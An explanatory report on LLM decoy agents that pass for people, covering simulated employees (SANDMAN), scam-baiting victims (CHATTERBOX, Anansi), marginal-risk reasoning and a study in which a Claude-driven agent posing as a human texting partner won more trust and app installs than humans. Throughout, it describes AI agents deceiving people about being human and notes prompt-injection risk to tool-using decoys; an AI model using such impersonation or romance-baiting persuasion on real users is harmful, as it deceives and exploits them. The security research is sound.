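# Dual-Use Risks of LLM Agents That Pass for People in Cyber Operations

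## What are decoy agents, and why are they called dual-use?

A decoy agent is a program that defenders run so that attackers will mistake it for a real person. A large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its messages and chooses its actions. Researchers have built decoy agents that imitate office employees to hold the attention of intruders in a company's network, and others that imitate victims of online scams to keep scammers talking and record their methods. A scam agent has much the same parts, but it poses as a person to win a target's trust and exploit it. Decoy agents are called dual-use because the technology behind them can be used both to protect people and to harm them.

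### Honeypots and honeytokens

Decoy agents are a recent kind of honeypot, a fake system or account that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. The US standards agency NIST compares the lure to honey for bears in its *honeypot* entry. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), traces the practice back to at least the 1980s. A honeypot also uses up time that attackers could have spent on real servers.

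They also get to skip a tedious job. On an ordinary network, a few malicious actions sit somewhere among millions of innocent ones, and telling them apart is slow work. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a honeypot, so any contact with it is suspicious. Lance Spitzner, in a paper that Symantec (2003) published, pointed out that this logic works just as well without a computer. A honeytoken, or canary, is a planted item, such as a false password, whose use reveals an intruder. Spitzner's example is a hospital that adds a record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. No doctor or nurse has any reason to open the record, so when an employee does open it, the hospital has probably caught someone browsing private files. (Only probably. Spitzner warns that the employee may just be confused, and that someone has to follow up.)

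Spitzner credits Augusto Paes de Barros with coining the word "honeytoken" in 2003, but the practice is much older. Mapmakers have put invented towns on their maps to catch rivals who copied them. In *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Cliff Stoll describes planting fake files to track a German hacker. The files included a postal address for requesting more documents, so Stoll was already inviting the hacker to correspond with a fictitious contact.

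### Safe or convincing

A false password takes almost no effort to make, but a whole fake computer is harder. People who build fake computers have long had to choose between making them safe and making them convincing.

A low-interaction honeypot only simulates a machine, returning prepared replies to a limited set of commands. It takes little time to set up and gives an attacker hardly any real system to abuse, but it is easy to recognize. Bridges and colleagues report that Morishita and co-workers wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 deployed honeypots. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system running real software. It withstands much closer inspection, but somebody has to maintain and watch it, and an attacker who takes it over has a working computer to misuse. Medium-interaction honeypots offer some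 real functions and limit the rest.

LLMs seemed to offer a way to avoid this trade-off. A language model can produce a plausible reply to nearly anything an attacker types, including commands that no programmer anticipated, without a real machine to run them. In principle, an LLM honeypot could be as convincing as a high-interaction honeypot while carrying no more risk than a low-interaction one.

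In practice the gain has been smaller, and Bridges and colleagues found only incremental progress in real deployments. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) concerns decoys for the directories where organizations list their users and machines. Its review of earlier work reports that LLM decoys made attackers less likely to compromise a real system, but slow replies could give the decoys away, and the models had trouble stating the correct date and time. The evidence is also limited by who encounters the decoys. Most honeypots on the open internet attract simple scripted attacks that don't justify the expense of a language model, while the small studies with human testers involve people too clever to be fooled by simulation alone. Bridges and colleagues conclude that LLM honeypots are best suited to automated attackers that themselves run on LLMs. *Honeyval*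 (2026), a test of web-server decoys discussed in a later section, gives some support to that view.

### What turns a language model into an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools over many steps. Earlier software agents followed rules written by programmers and handled unforeseen situations badly. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, date the shift to LLM agents from 2020 onward, when models learned new tasks from a few examples and developers connected them to searchable document collections and outside tools.

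Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2025), in *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents*, use a scheme called CoALA to describe the parts of a decoy agent. An agent has memory, a set of available actions and a procedure for choosing among them. Suppose a decoy plays an accounts clerk. One part of its memory holds facts about the clerk, such as name, job and temperament. Another holds past events, such as leaving a spreadsheet unfinished yesterday. A third holds what is relevant now, such as the time and a message that has just arrived. Its knowledge of how to do things comes from the code and the model's training. The program gives the model the relevant memories and the available actions, the model picks an action, and a tool carries it out, for example by opening a browser or typing into a document. The result goes into memory and the cycle repeats. The model can also plan a sequence of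 tasks, such as a whole working day, before it begins.

The clerk's persona is its invented identity, history and manner. Memory and a persona give the decoy a chance of staying consistent over days or weeks, which a series of separate replies would not. Tools let it leave the traces a working person would. An intruder who gains the clerk's trust still hasn't reached a real person, and the clerk has no real payroll to hand over.

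The argument that agents ease the old trade-off is mostly right, but giving them tools brings back some of the risk. Xu and colleagues describe a weakness in which an agent fails to distinguish its operator's instructions from other text it processes. A decoy is meant to read text from hostile strangers. If one of them can get it to follow an instruction, a decoy with real tools is more dangerous to its owner than a program with prepared replies. Defenders therefore still have to isolate a decoy agent, as they would any honeypot.

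### Fake machines and fake people

Most LLM honeypots imitate machines. When an intruder types a command, the honeypot replies with what a server might have returned. Decoys that imitate people are a smaller field and the main subject here.

Decoy personas predate language models. MITRE is a US non-profit research organization whose public catalogs of attack and defense methods are standard references in computer security. One of its older catalogs, since retired, suggested inventing an employee with hobbies, outside interests and personal accounts. MITRE's current entry, *Decoy Persona*, covers false online identities that defenders create to misdirect, deceive or interact with adversaries, along with the email addresses and social media profiles that go with them. It also notes that somebody has to keep updating the persona or it goes stale. Unlike a fake patient record, which can sit untouched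 for years, an invented colleague who never posts or answers messages soon looks fake.

Language models take over much of that labor, and designers have used them in two different ways. SANDMAN, which Newsham and colleagues built at Lancaster University, produces the computer activity of an imaginary office worker for an intruder to observe, without talking to anyone. The same team's *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (2025) calls such systems "Deceptive Agents." CHATTERBOX, which Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues built at UC San Diego and describe in *Victim as a Service* (2025), plays a potential victim in conversations with scammers that can run for weeks. The next section explains how both work.

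The honeypot rule, that nobody has a legitimate reason to be there, doesn't quite hold when the bait appears to be a person, because people have many innocent reasons to write to each other. A message to a fake profile might come from a scammer, a recruiter, or somebody lonely who liked a post. Spokoyny and colleagues have a person check early on whether a conversation looks like a scam. Without some check of that kind, a decoy agent could deceive the public it is supposed to protect.

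### The attacker's side

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. For example, a caller tells a pensioner that the bank will freeze their account today unless they read out the code on their phone. The pensioner reads it out, so the caller gets the code without any software failure or leaked password.

Impersonation is one form of social engineering. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes attackers who pose as a trusted person or organization to get the target to do something for them. For example, an email that appears to come from the boss might ask for a payment to a new account, or a caller claiming to be from the help desk might ask for someone's login.

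Until April 2026, ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attack methods, had a single heading for avoiding detection, "Defense Evasion". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record its division into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The difference is like that between a burglar who walks past a security camera dressed as a courier and one who cuts the camera's cable. MITRE's *Stealth* entry describes attackers who leave defenses intact and mimic normal activity, trying to be indistinguishable from everyone else. A decoy employee has the same aim, since it succeeds when an observer cannot tell its working day from a real employee's.

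The resemblance is even closer for personas. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2020) covers attackers who create accounts and build an identity with a public presence, a history and suitable affiliations, perhaps with photos and a network of contacts. Apart from who does it and to whom, this is nearly the same activity as the one in the defensive entry on decoy personas. According to the attack entry, ordinary preventive controls do little against it because the work happens on outside websites, where the target organization can't see it.

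### Dual use

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it marks goods with both civilian and military uses, but its meaning has since widened. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) uses it for technology that can bring substantial social benefit and can also do harm, and notes that people in nuclear and life-science research were discussing the dilemma long before language models existed. The paper focuses on LLM agents that simulate populations. A good simulation of the crowd at a large event helps planners find the weak points in an evacuation route, but it would also help an attacker find them.

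Decoy agents are an unusually pure case of dual use because, like scam agents, they persuade whoever is at the other end that a program is a person. A power reactor and a bomb, by contrast, draw on some of the same physics but are different objects, and an inspector can tell which one a country is building. Newsham and colleagues defend their system on the principle of "rightful deception," which holds that an intruder with malicious intent has no legitimate claim to the truth. That seems a reasonable defense of how they use the system, but it depends entirely on who is being deceived, and the software does not determine that. The researchers describe the architecture as general-purpose and modifiable, and they acknowledge that such agents could worsen existing risks of misinformation and tailored persuasion.

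### Marginal risk

It doesn't follow that publishing a decoy design does much harm. Nearly everything useful is dual-use to some degree, email included. What matters is how much difference the design makes, and the usual name for that is marginal risk: the harm a design or release adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. Written as a subtraction,

marginal risk = expected harm with the design available − expected harm without it.

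Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea of marginal risk for AI models that anyone can download. Here, marginal risk is how much these models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. They reviewed seven commonly feared misuses, including scams, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed this risk. Researchers had shown that a model could do something harmful, but often had not asked whether a criminal could have done it without the model.

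The second term of the subtraction is hard to define because "without it" can mean several things. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, and a company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from one that already has the riskiest models available, and finds that major developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

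How much risk a published decoy agent seems to add can depend on the baseline. Compared with what was possible in 2022, before ChatGPT made fluent conversation easy to automate, a design for an agent that can keep up a correspondence indefinitely looks alarming, but most of that risk comes from the underlying model. The same design may add very little to what any competent programmer can build today. This second comparison is fairer to the individual researcher, but it misses cumulative effects. If ten publications each make scammers 5 percent more effective than they were the day before, each increase looks negligible, but together they make scammers about 63 percent more effective (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It is probably best to judge each design against the tools available when it appears, and to track the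 total increase separately.

The central question is whether a design made to fool intruders also helps scammers fool the public. A decent argument that it doesn't is that a decoy like CHATTERBOX waits for strangers to write first, so its design offers little help with finding victims and none with collecting their money. Scammers also managed long conversations before they had software to help. The design might still be useful to them, because defenders have the harder task. An intruder may be actively looking for fakes, whereas a scammer can write to thousands of people and needs only a few who aren't. If researchers find a way to keep a persona believable under suspicion for a month, it should work at least as well on people who suspect nothing. How much this would help a criminal depends on whether a lack of believability ever held scams back and, if it did, whether general-purpose models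 had already solved that problem.

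## How do defenders make software pass for a person?

An intruder on a company network mostly sees what an employee leaves behind, such as open documents, browsing history and sent emails, so SANDMAN, the simulated employee, has to make these traces convincing. CHATTERBOX, the simulated scam victim, has to give convincing answers to a scammer's questions. The evidence that the imitation works is much stronger for CHATTERBOX than for SANDMAN.

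### An employee made of parts

GHOSTS, a forerunner of SANDMAN, did not use a language model. In *GHOSTS in the Machine*, Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018) describe building it at Carnegie Mellon University for cyber-warfare exercises, in which military teams practice defending a network. Without ordinary users on the practice network, trainees could treat all activity as the enemy's. GHOSTS therefore supplies non-player characters, a gaming term for characters that no player controls. They browse the web, write office documents and email each other.

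When considering a feature for GHOSTS, the designers asked whether its effect would look reasonable to somebody looking over the character's shoulder. GHOSTS therefore operates the actual browser on the machine. Generating web traffic directly would have been easier, but the designers expected trainees to notice. Participants in one exercise reported high realism, and higher realism ratings were associated with higher ratings of the training's value. However, the participants knew they were in a simulation, and an intruder has more reason to check whether the activity is real.

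The Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* page lists machine-learning components among the later additions to GHOSTS. The latest version can use generative AI to animate its characters, according to *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026). The simulated staff in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) still follow scripted routines, with some randomness in the timing. Scripts are probably a sensible choice when a trainer needs to simulate many repeatable working days with few resources and nobody will read the documents the staff produce.

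Newsham and colleagues took SANDMAN's task categories from GHOSTS and used a language model for the planning and writing. The accounts clerk from the previous section, this time with a conscientious personality, can illustrate how the parts fit together.

The *profile* holds the clerk's identity and temperament. The *decision engine* is the main program and runs everything else. It starts each day by planning the rest of it. It sends a language model the profile, any relevant *memory* and a menu of available activities, and the model returns a schedule with a duration for each activity. This schedule becomes the *task list*. Newsham and colleagues worked out the most common activity at each point in a conscientious agent's day. The sequence resembles a person's day, though it doesn't quite match any real job. It starts with work, a meeting, lunch and research, then moves on to reflection,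 exercise, reading and social media, with a break before the end.

Suppose the next item on the engine's task list is to write a report. A *generator* prompts a language model for the text, supplying the persona, the memory and the details of the task. A *channel* then enters the text into a real application. The Word channel types it into Microsoft Word at roughly human speed, and may include typing mistakes, so somebody watching the machine sees the document grow line by line. The engine then starts the next task. For web browsing, a separate channel operates Firefox, typing in the address bar and scrolling.

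Most of this is ordinary office automation. The language model adds a plan that no programmer wrote and documents that differ from one another.

The plan is also SANDMAN's weak point, because in this version the engine works through the schedule in order, whatever happens. A real clerk often interrupts planned work to deal with someone else's emergency. Newsham and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't adapt in real time and that each one works alone, so an agent with a meeting on its schedule has nobody to meet.

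### Did the personalities work?

Newsham and colleagues suggest running enough agents at once to simulate a whole organization, so that an attacker can't tell real assets from decoys. With that many agents, similar behavior becomes a problem. If fifty simulated clerks all take a coffee break at the same time and then write a document for exactly an hour, an intruder can tell they are fake without looking closely at any of them.

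In early trials, the model tended to schedule activities in the order in which they appeared on the menu. Shuffling the menu before each request and adding a general instruction weakened this tendency, but the correlation between an activity's place on the menu and its place in the day was still 0.71 for exercise. It was only 0.24 for lunch, presumably because the model had learned when people usually eat.

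To make the agents differ from each other, the researchers used the five-factor model, a standard description of personality in psychology. It scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, a short description of someone high or low in one trait, then had it fill in a personality questionnaire. The descriptions changed the intended trait, but they also changed others. Describing a conscientious person raised the conscientiousness score from 3.55 to 4.83 out of 5, but it also raised agreeableness from 3.39 to 4.28 and lowered neuroticism from 3.04 to 1.96.

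The main experiment produced 500 schedules for each of the ten personalities and 500 with no personality. The available activities included "work," which was separate from email, meetings and research. Highly conscientious agents scheduled an average of 85.1 minutes of it, compared with 63.9 for agents with no personality. The results for the other personalities make it less clear that this difference arose because the model linked conscientiousness with working harder and planned accordingly.

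| Trait described to the model | Average "work" task, high (minutes) | Average "work" task, low (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 85.1 | 66.3 |
| Extraversion | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Agreeableness | 74.1 | 78.8 |
| Neuroticism | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| No personality | 63.9 | 63.9 |

Every personality lengthened the work task, though the careless one added so little time that it could be chance. Low openness added 18.4 minutes, nearly as much as the 21 added by high conscientiousness. The other nine personalities, excluding high conscientiousness, averaged 75.1 minutes, about 11 above baseline. So around half of the increase under high conscientiousness came from giving the model any personality at all.

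Comparing the two ends of the same trait is fairer, since both involve a description. The gap between them is 18.8 minutes for conscientiousness, 12.7 for openness and under 5 for each of the others. Conscientiousness does seem to matter, and more than anything else the researchers tried.

Even that depends on whether one counts the length of a work task or the total work in a day, because some agents scheduled the task more often than others. Multiplying average length by average frequency gives about 94 minutes a day for the conscientious agents, 97 for those low in openness and 104 for the disagreeable ones, which is not the ranking that personality theory would predict. Choices unrelated to personality also mattered. In the early trials, shuffling the menu and adding the general instruction cut the average work task from 122.8 minutes to 73.2, a bigger change than any personality produced.

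Introversion had a clearer effect. Agents low in extraversion scheduled about half as many calls and meetings as the baseline agents (0.52 of each per day, against roughly 1) and took more personal time. This fits the trait, but the approach misses that introverted employees still attend meetings other people schedule. Newsham and colleagues concede that relationships, workplace dynamics and spontaneous decisions also shape a day.

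The experiment shows that a short description can produce varied schedules, with some of the variation in the expected direction. It did not test whether the schedules would fool anyone, since no attacker or other observer judged the agents. The researchers say they still need tests with real observers and a proper definition of "believable."

Researchers have run such tests on other decoys, but those imitated machines rather than people. In one experiment that Bridges and colleagues survey, 18 people used an LLM honeypot and a conventional version of it, and nearly 80 percent found the LLM version more realistic.

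*PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated judge that can test simulated people. It is a neural network, trained at the University of Virginia on records of which devices connected to what, and when. The network examines each device's day minute by minute, looking for patterns typical of people, and it told human from non-human activity with more than 90 percent accuracy. The team then tested a widely used scripted simulated user, found consistent patterns that gave the software away, and used them to build a more human-looking version.

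The 90 percent figure should be read with care because the non-human examples were thermostats and other automated systems, which are easier to tell from a person's laptop than a good imitation of a person would be. Few intruders will have months of labeled traffic to learn from. Still, PHASE points to a gap in the look-over-the-shoulder standard, since a decoy can type convincingly on the screen while its network traffic looks nothing like a person's.

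### Deciding what to do next

People don't always do the tasks on a to-do list in order. *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, the follow-up from Lancaster, addresses this part of SANDMAN's rigidity. The researchers gave an agent one of 500 ready-made schedules as a to-do list. At each step, the model was given its personality, the current time, and the finished and remaining tasks, and it chose what to do next. The agent had to finish every task, so its personality could change only the order.

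With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the changes were mostly what a psychologist would expect. Conscientious agents moved work-related tasks forward, while careless ones chose personal time, reading and social media. Extraverted agents moved teamwork, meetings and calls forward, while introverted ones preferred to reflect or read.

The researchers measured how much the order changed using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. They scaled it from 0, where the agent kept the original order, to 1, where the order was as different as possible. With no personality, GPT-4o scored 0.25 and on average followed about the first half of the list exactly. When told to be careless, it scored almost 0.9.

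GPT-3.5-Turbo, by contrast, scored 0.78 with no personality and between 0.80 and 0.86 with one. It already scrambled the list without a personality, so adding one could change little. This is a problem for the original experiment, which relied on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it also suggests that stronger models stay in character better, which favors the design. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better still.

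The plausibility test is rather lenient. The researchers compared the agents' choices with what psychologists have written about each trait, but language models have absorbed much of that writing, along with clichés about disorganized people, so an agent that acts out the stereotype passes. Real people are less consistent, and an introvert who puts off every call might look stranger to someone watching over time than one who sometimes calls promptly.

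### A victim who answers back

People were using bots to waste scammers' time well before ChatGPT. One phone bot, Lenny, played prerecorded clips in a loop. More recently, the British telecommunications company O2 built Daisy, an AI "granny." *Beyond the Prank* (2026), an interview study of hobbyists who bait technical-support scammers, reports that O2 drew on recordings from Jim Browning, a well-known member of that community.

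CHATTERBOX has a more ambitious aim, which is to see a scam through to the point where the scammer asks for money. Spokoyny and colleagues built it for scams in which a stranger becomes a friend or romantic interest over weeks and then introduces an investment. They cite an estimate of $75 billion in losses between 2020 and 2024, yet they knew of no collection of complete transcripts. (The workers who send the messages are often trafficking victims themselves. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which the next section covers, asks what happens when an agent does their job.)

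The system has 37 personas, 20 women and 17 men, aged from their thirties to their seventies. Each has fixed facts, such as a job, a family, hobbies and finances, and looser rules about manner. A *seeding module* keeps the personas' accounts active on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. A *polling module* collects incoming messages and puts them in a *queue* for the *honeypot LLM*, which drafts replies. Other models turn the scammer's photos and voice notes into text descriptions so that the honeypot LLM can respond to them. People approve, edit or replace the drafts through a *review interface*.

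Image models also produced a set of selfies for each persona, and the team checked by hand that the selfies looked real and did not resemble any actual person.

The model had little trouble writing fluent English, but in pilot runs it said good morning in the evening, talked about weekend plans in the middle of the week and ignored gaps of several days that a person would have apologized for. It also tried to send photos on platforms where the system couldn't send any. The team had to supply the persona's local time and the name of the current app with each exchange, details that are easy to overlook because people know them without being told.

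Some early models also refused to give the personal details a trusting victim would give. Others wrote long, polished answers that sounded too helpful, and scammers sometimes asked whether they were talking to an AI. Later models followed the persona more closely and wrote more naturally.

### Twenty-eight days with Jason

Spokoyny and colleagues illustrate all this with a conversation from a pilot version of the system. The persona was Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer.

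On day 0 a stranger on Truth Social complimented Jason's posts. The stranger claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, asked about Jason's age, work and routine, and sent a selfie. Jason answered briefly and complimented the picture. The exchange took five days to reach its twelfth message, in which the stranger said they didn't use Truth Social much and asked whether Jason had WhatsApp or Telegram.

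The pace picked up on WhatsApp, with greetings every morning, talk about meals and exercise, and short videos. The beautician asked for a photo, and the system sent one of Jason's synthetic selfies. Jason mentioned trying to be in bed by 23:00, and the beautician mentioned going to bed at around 23:30. The beautician then sent a link to a Bitcoin magazine, casually asked whether Jason had heard of Bitcoin, talked about relatives who understood investing, and offered to teach him.

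Jason was interested but slow to understand, which kept the beautician explaining. Jason guessed the amount of Bitcoin in hand at a little over $300 and mentioned being worried about managing it. On day 12, after learning that Jason had an iPhone 12, the beautician pushed Jason to install a trading app from outside the official app store, which was the purpose of the friendship. Jason never confirmed installing it. The team ended the conversation after 28 days, and the beautician wrote, "I'm very worried about you."

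Jason says nothing clever in the excerpts, and cleverness would probably have made him less convincing. The scammer chose the topics and supplied the enthusiasm. To play a victim, the software only has to keep answering, remember what was said and seem believably bad with technology.

### What seven weeks of scammers showed

The full system ran from July 7 to August 25, 2025. Scammers made contact from 4,725 accounts, and the team engaged with 568 of them. Conversations averaged 44.3 messages and 7.8 days. The longest lasted 46.3 days, and the most messages in any one conversation was 487.

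Those averages somewhat overstate the system's performance, because they cover only conversations of at least ten turns and a few very long ones pull them up. More than half of the conversations reached 26 messages and lasted over 3.5 days, which is a better guide to the typical case. In total, the scammers sent 21,096 messages and the personas sent 10,480, or about two scammer messages for each persona reply.

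The scammer asked to move to another app in 63.4 percent of conversations, usually early on. WhatsApp accounted for 54 percent of these requests. About a third of conversations moved to WhatsApp, and they ran much longer, with medians of 55 and 73 messages depending on where they began, against about 20 for those that didn't move. Moving may not have kept the scammers interested, because one who already believed in the persona was more likely both to move and to keep talking, and a conversation that ended on its second day had little chance to move.

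A week of conversation with a scammer usually doesn't reveal where the money goes. Scammers who gave a cryptocurrency address or a payment account typically did so after 70 or more messages, and most conversations never got that far. Only 16.9 percent of all conversations, and 36.9 percent of those that moved to WhatsApp, produced any of the evidence on the team's list, which included web links, payment accounts, email addresses and images related to the scam. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9 percent.

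It did show how the scammers build trust. A language model sorted their tactics into nine types. Friendliness and flattery appeared in 95.7 percent of conversations, claims of authority in 12.9 percent and urgency in 6.7 percent. The usual advice to be wary of anyone who rushes you would therefore miss most of these scams. Some scammers warned the personas about scams, apparently to make their own later requests seem safer.

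In most conversations, the scammers also tested whether the persona was real, with methods ranging from a direct question to a request for a selfie (20.1 percent). Some used "alaye," a codeword that helps Nigerian fraudsters recognize each other and avoid wasting time. The honeypot LLM asked what it meant, as a real target likely would. Another scammer sent a persona a message in Chinese that appears to be a request for a chatbot to improve a sentence, so that scammer may have been using a chatbot too.

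CHATTERBOX could not hold a voice or video call, make screenshots or converse in any language but English. It could continue conversations on WhatsApp but not on Telegram or Signal, so the personas had to make excuses. The language model cost only $72.61 for a month, not counting the phones and the staff. People supervised the model by approving the first ten exchanges with each scammer, checking in regularly after that, and signing off on every selfie and every move to WhatsApp.

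Spokoyny and colleagues also don't report how often the system failed. They set out to show that it was feasible, not to explain why scammers left. A scammer who stopped replying may have spotted the decoy, lost access to the account or found a more promising victim.

### How convincing is convincing enough?

Other deployments suggest that software can pass for a person fairly easily, at least at the start. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system that emailed known scammers, using ChatGPT to draft the victim's messages. It started 2,638 conversations, and 48.7 percent got a reply. About half of the addresses that didn't reply were already inactive. The paper reports that scammers disclosed financial information, such as bank accounts for receiving stolen money, at a rate of about 32 percent. Scammers who work by email often want a bank transfer soon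 after the first reply, unlike patient investment scammers, which may explain why these results look far better than CHATTERBOX's.

The email system also gives a rough measure of how much the human editor contributes. For 120 days the operators sent the model's drafts unedited after a safety review, and for 34 days they could rewrite them. They accepted about 70 percent of drafts. Scammers replied in 47.8 percent of the unedited conversations and 51.0 percent of those where operators could edit. Once a scammer had replied, the unedited conversations ran longer, at 14.2 messages against 11.7. Editing may not explain this difference, because the 34-day period left less time for long conversations to develop. The results suggest that the unedited drafts were good enough to keep scammers answering.

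*Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) uses a simulated victim in job scams, in which fake recruiters offer easy online tasks and then demand deposits. Unlike CHATTERBOX, the system makes first contact. Over ten months it messaged 7,028 phone numbers that people had reported as scams, and 1,901 scammers engaged, although none had messaged the system's numbers before. This suggests that they keep no record of whom they have contacted and treat anyone who replies as a potential victim.

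Job scams follow a script, so Anansi didn't need to be as charming as CHATTERBOX, but it had to be better at following instructions. It registered on the scammers' websites and asked where to send cryptocurrency. It collected 354 distinct addresses, which had received about $12.3 million. People still watched the conversations and stepped in when a reply looked artificial.

Scammers may be this careless because decoys are still rare. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when decoys are no longer rare. In its game, a scammer doesn't know whether the target is a victim or a decoy, and each reply gives a green, yellow or red signal that shifts the scammer's belief. A scammer who wrongly suspects a real victim loses a payment, while one who trusts a decoy can lose a bank account because the defenders report it.

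A stripped-down version of the choice shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a decoy, *V* the scammer's expected takings from a real victim and *L* the cost of losing the account. Revealing the account pays only if

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose *V* is $500 and *L* is $1,500. The scammer should stop once *p* reaches 25 percent. If 5 percent of targets are decoys, *p* starts well below that threshold. Now suppose the target says something odd, and decoys say such things four times as often as victims do. By Bayes' rule, *p* rises from 5 to about 17 percent. A second, independent oddity of the same kind raises *p* to about 46 percent, and the scammer should leave.

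A decoy can therefore behave oddly, as long as real victims behave that way about as often. Real victims are often slow, confused and unable to install an app, which helps explain why Jason's fumbling worked. Few of them write long, polished answers, so a decoy that does risks being detected.

In the simulations of Satyam and colleagues, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up a large enough share of targets. When both sides improve at the same pace, the decoys' mimicry gains more than the scammers' detection does. Both results depend on the parameters that the researchers chose, and no real scammers took part. The model also accounts for the burden on defenders, who may need to replace a persona once scammers have identified it. That burden could matter in practice, since an experienced scambaiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* said that scammers "catch on very quickly" to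 predictable automation, and a thousand copies of Jason would be predictable because they would all behave alike.

A decoy can also play a victim so well that it gives away real secrets. *Game of Phones* (2026) ran 300 simulated phone scams between language models, with one model as the scammer and the other as a naive victim. In the games that the scammer won, the victim typically stalled, pretended to be confused and then handed over the real credentials. A decoy playing someone who would eventually give in may give in too, so it is safer not to give it any real secrets.

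An intruder inspecting SANDMAN's clerk would be much harder to fool than the scammers who wrote to Jason. The scammers saw only what Jason sent and could attribute every gap to a busy life. An intruder with access to the clerk's computer could compare the calendar with the inbox and the documents with the network traffic, and notice that no one else ever attended the clerk's meetings. But an intruder in a hurry may check none of this. Newsham and colleagues propose trials against real adversaries in an isolated network, which would show how closely intruders look.

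## What happens when the same kind of agent is turned on ordinary people?

The scammers who wrote to CHATTERBOX wanted to find a victim, so they had a reason to believe they had found one. Ordinary people have no such reason to believe a stranger who texts them, so a scam agent has to win their interest first. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper at the August 2026 USENIX Security conference. Twenty-two people spent a week texting two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an LLM agent. They trusted the agent more than the human. About ten of them installed an app when the agent asked, and four did when the human asked. The trust result is fairly solid for such a small study, but the app result is weaker than it looks.

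### A week with two strangers

The experiment simulates romance baiting, the kind of scam the beautician tried on Jason. Gressel and colleagues divide it into three stages, the hook (finding a target), the line (building trust over weeks) and the sinker (taking the money). They tested only the second stage, which is mostly friendly conversation.

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 dropped out, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant had to text both partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, with no calls, pictures or voice notes. The partners wrote first and introduced themselves as part of the study team. Each participant got partners of the opposite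 gender, as in a typical scam, but the conversations stayed platonic.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote the agent's side of the conversation, and GPT-4o summarized each day's chat. The agent played either Jairam, a software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi. The researchers based both characters on scammers' playbooks and real conversations with victims. They also gave the agent a week-long plan that gradually moved to more personal topics. The human partners played similar characters and followed the same general approach, each with their own plan.

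An ethics board approved the deception. Software scanned the messages for signs of distress, staff read the chats twice a day, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

### Which kind of trust?

After the seventh day, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from three published questionnaires, one of which supplied two scales.

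| Scale | Typical question behind the statements | p-value for the agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliableness | Would this partner keep a promise? | 0.076 |
| Emotional trust | Could I confide in this partner? | 0.004 |
| Online trust | Was I comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.085 |
| Connection | Did our chats make me feel less lonely? | 0.020 |
| Overall | (average of the scales) | 0.007 |

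The average overall score was 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the human, according to Greenberg (2026) in the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if people in general trusted the two partners equally.

Twenty-two people is a small sample, but each of them rated both partners, so the test measures the gap between each person's two ratings. It therefore doesn't matter that some people trust everyone and others trust nobody. With 22 people, a p-value of 0.007 means that the average gap, which favored the agent, was about 0.64 times the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants, or about six people, would have trusted the human more.

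The lead was clearest on the two scales that measure warmth. On reliableness and online trust, it could plausibly be chance. One of the three statements on the online scale is about whether people express the same opinions on WhatsApp as in real life, which has little to do with either partner and probably blurred the comparison. The participants' comments fit this pattern. One called the agent "a very good listener," and another found its company "almost addictive." They were describing somebody pleasant to talk to, which isn't quite the same as somebody they would trust with money.

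### Ten people against four

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The paper reports that 46 percent (about ten people) installed it for the agent and 18 percent (about four) for the human partner.

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no significance test for it. The right test requires knowing how many people installed both apps, which they don't report. The comparison depends on how many people said yes to only one partner, because those who gave both partners the same answer don't show which was more persuasive.

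| Installed both apps | Only the agent's app | Only the human's app | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

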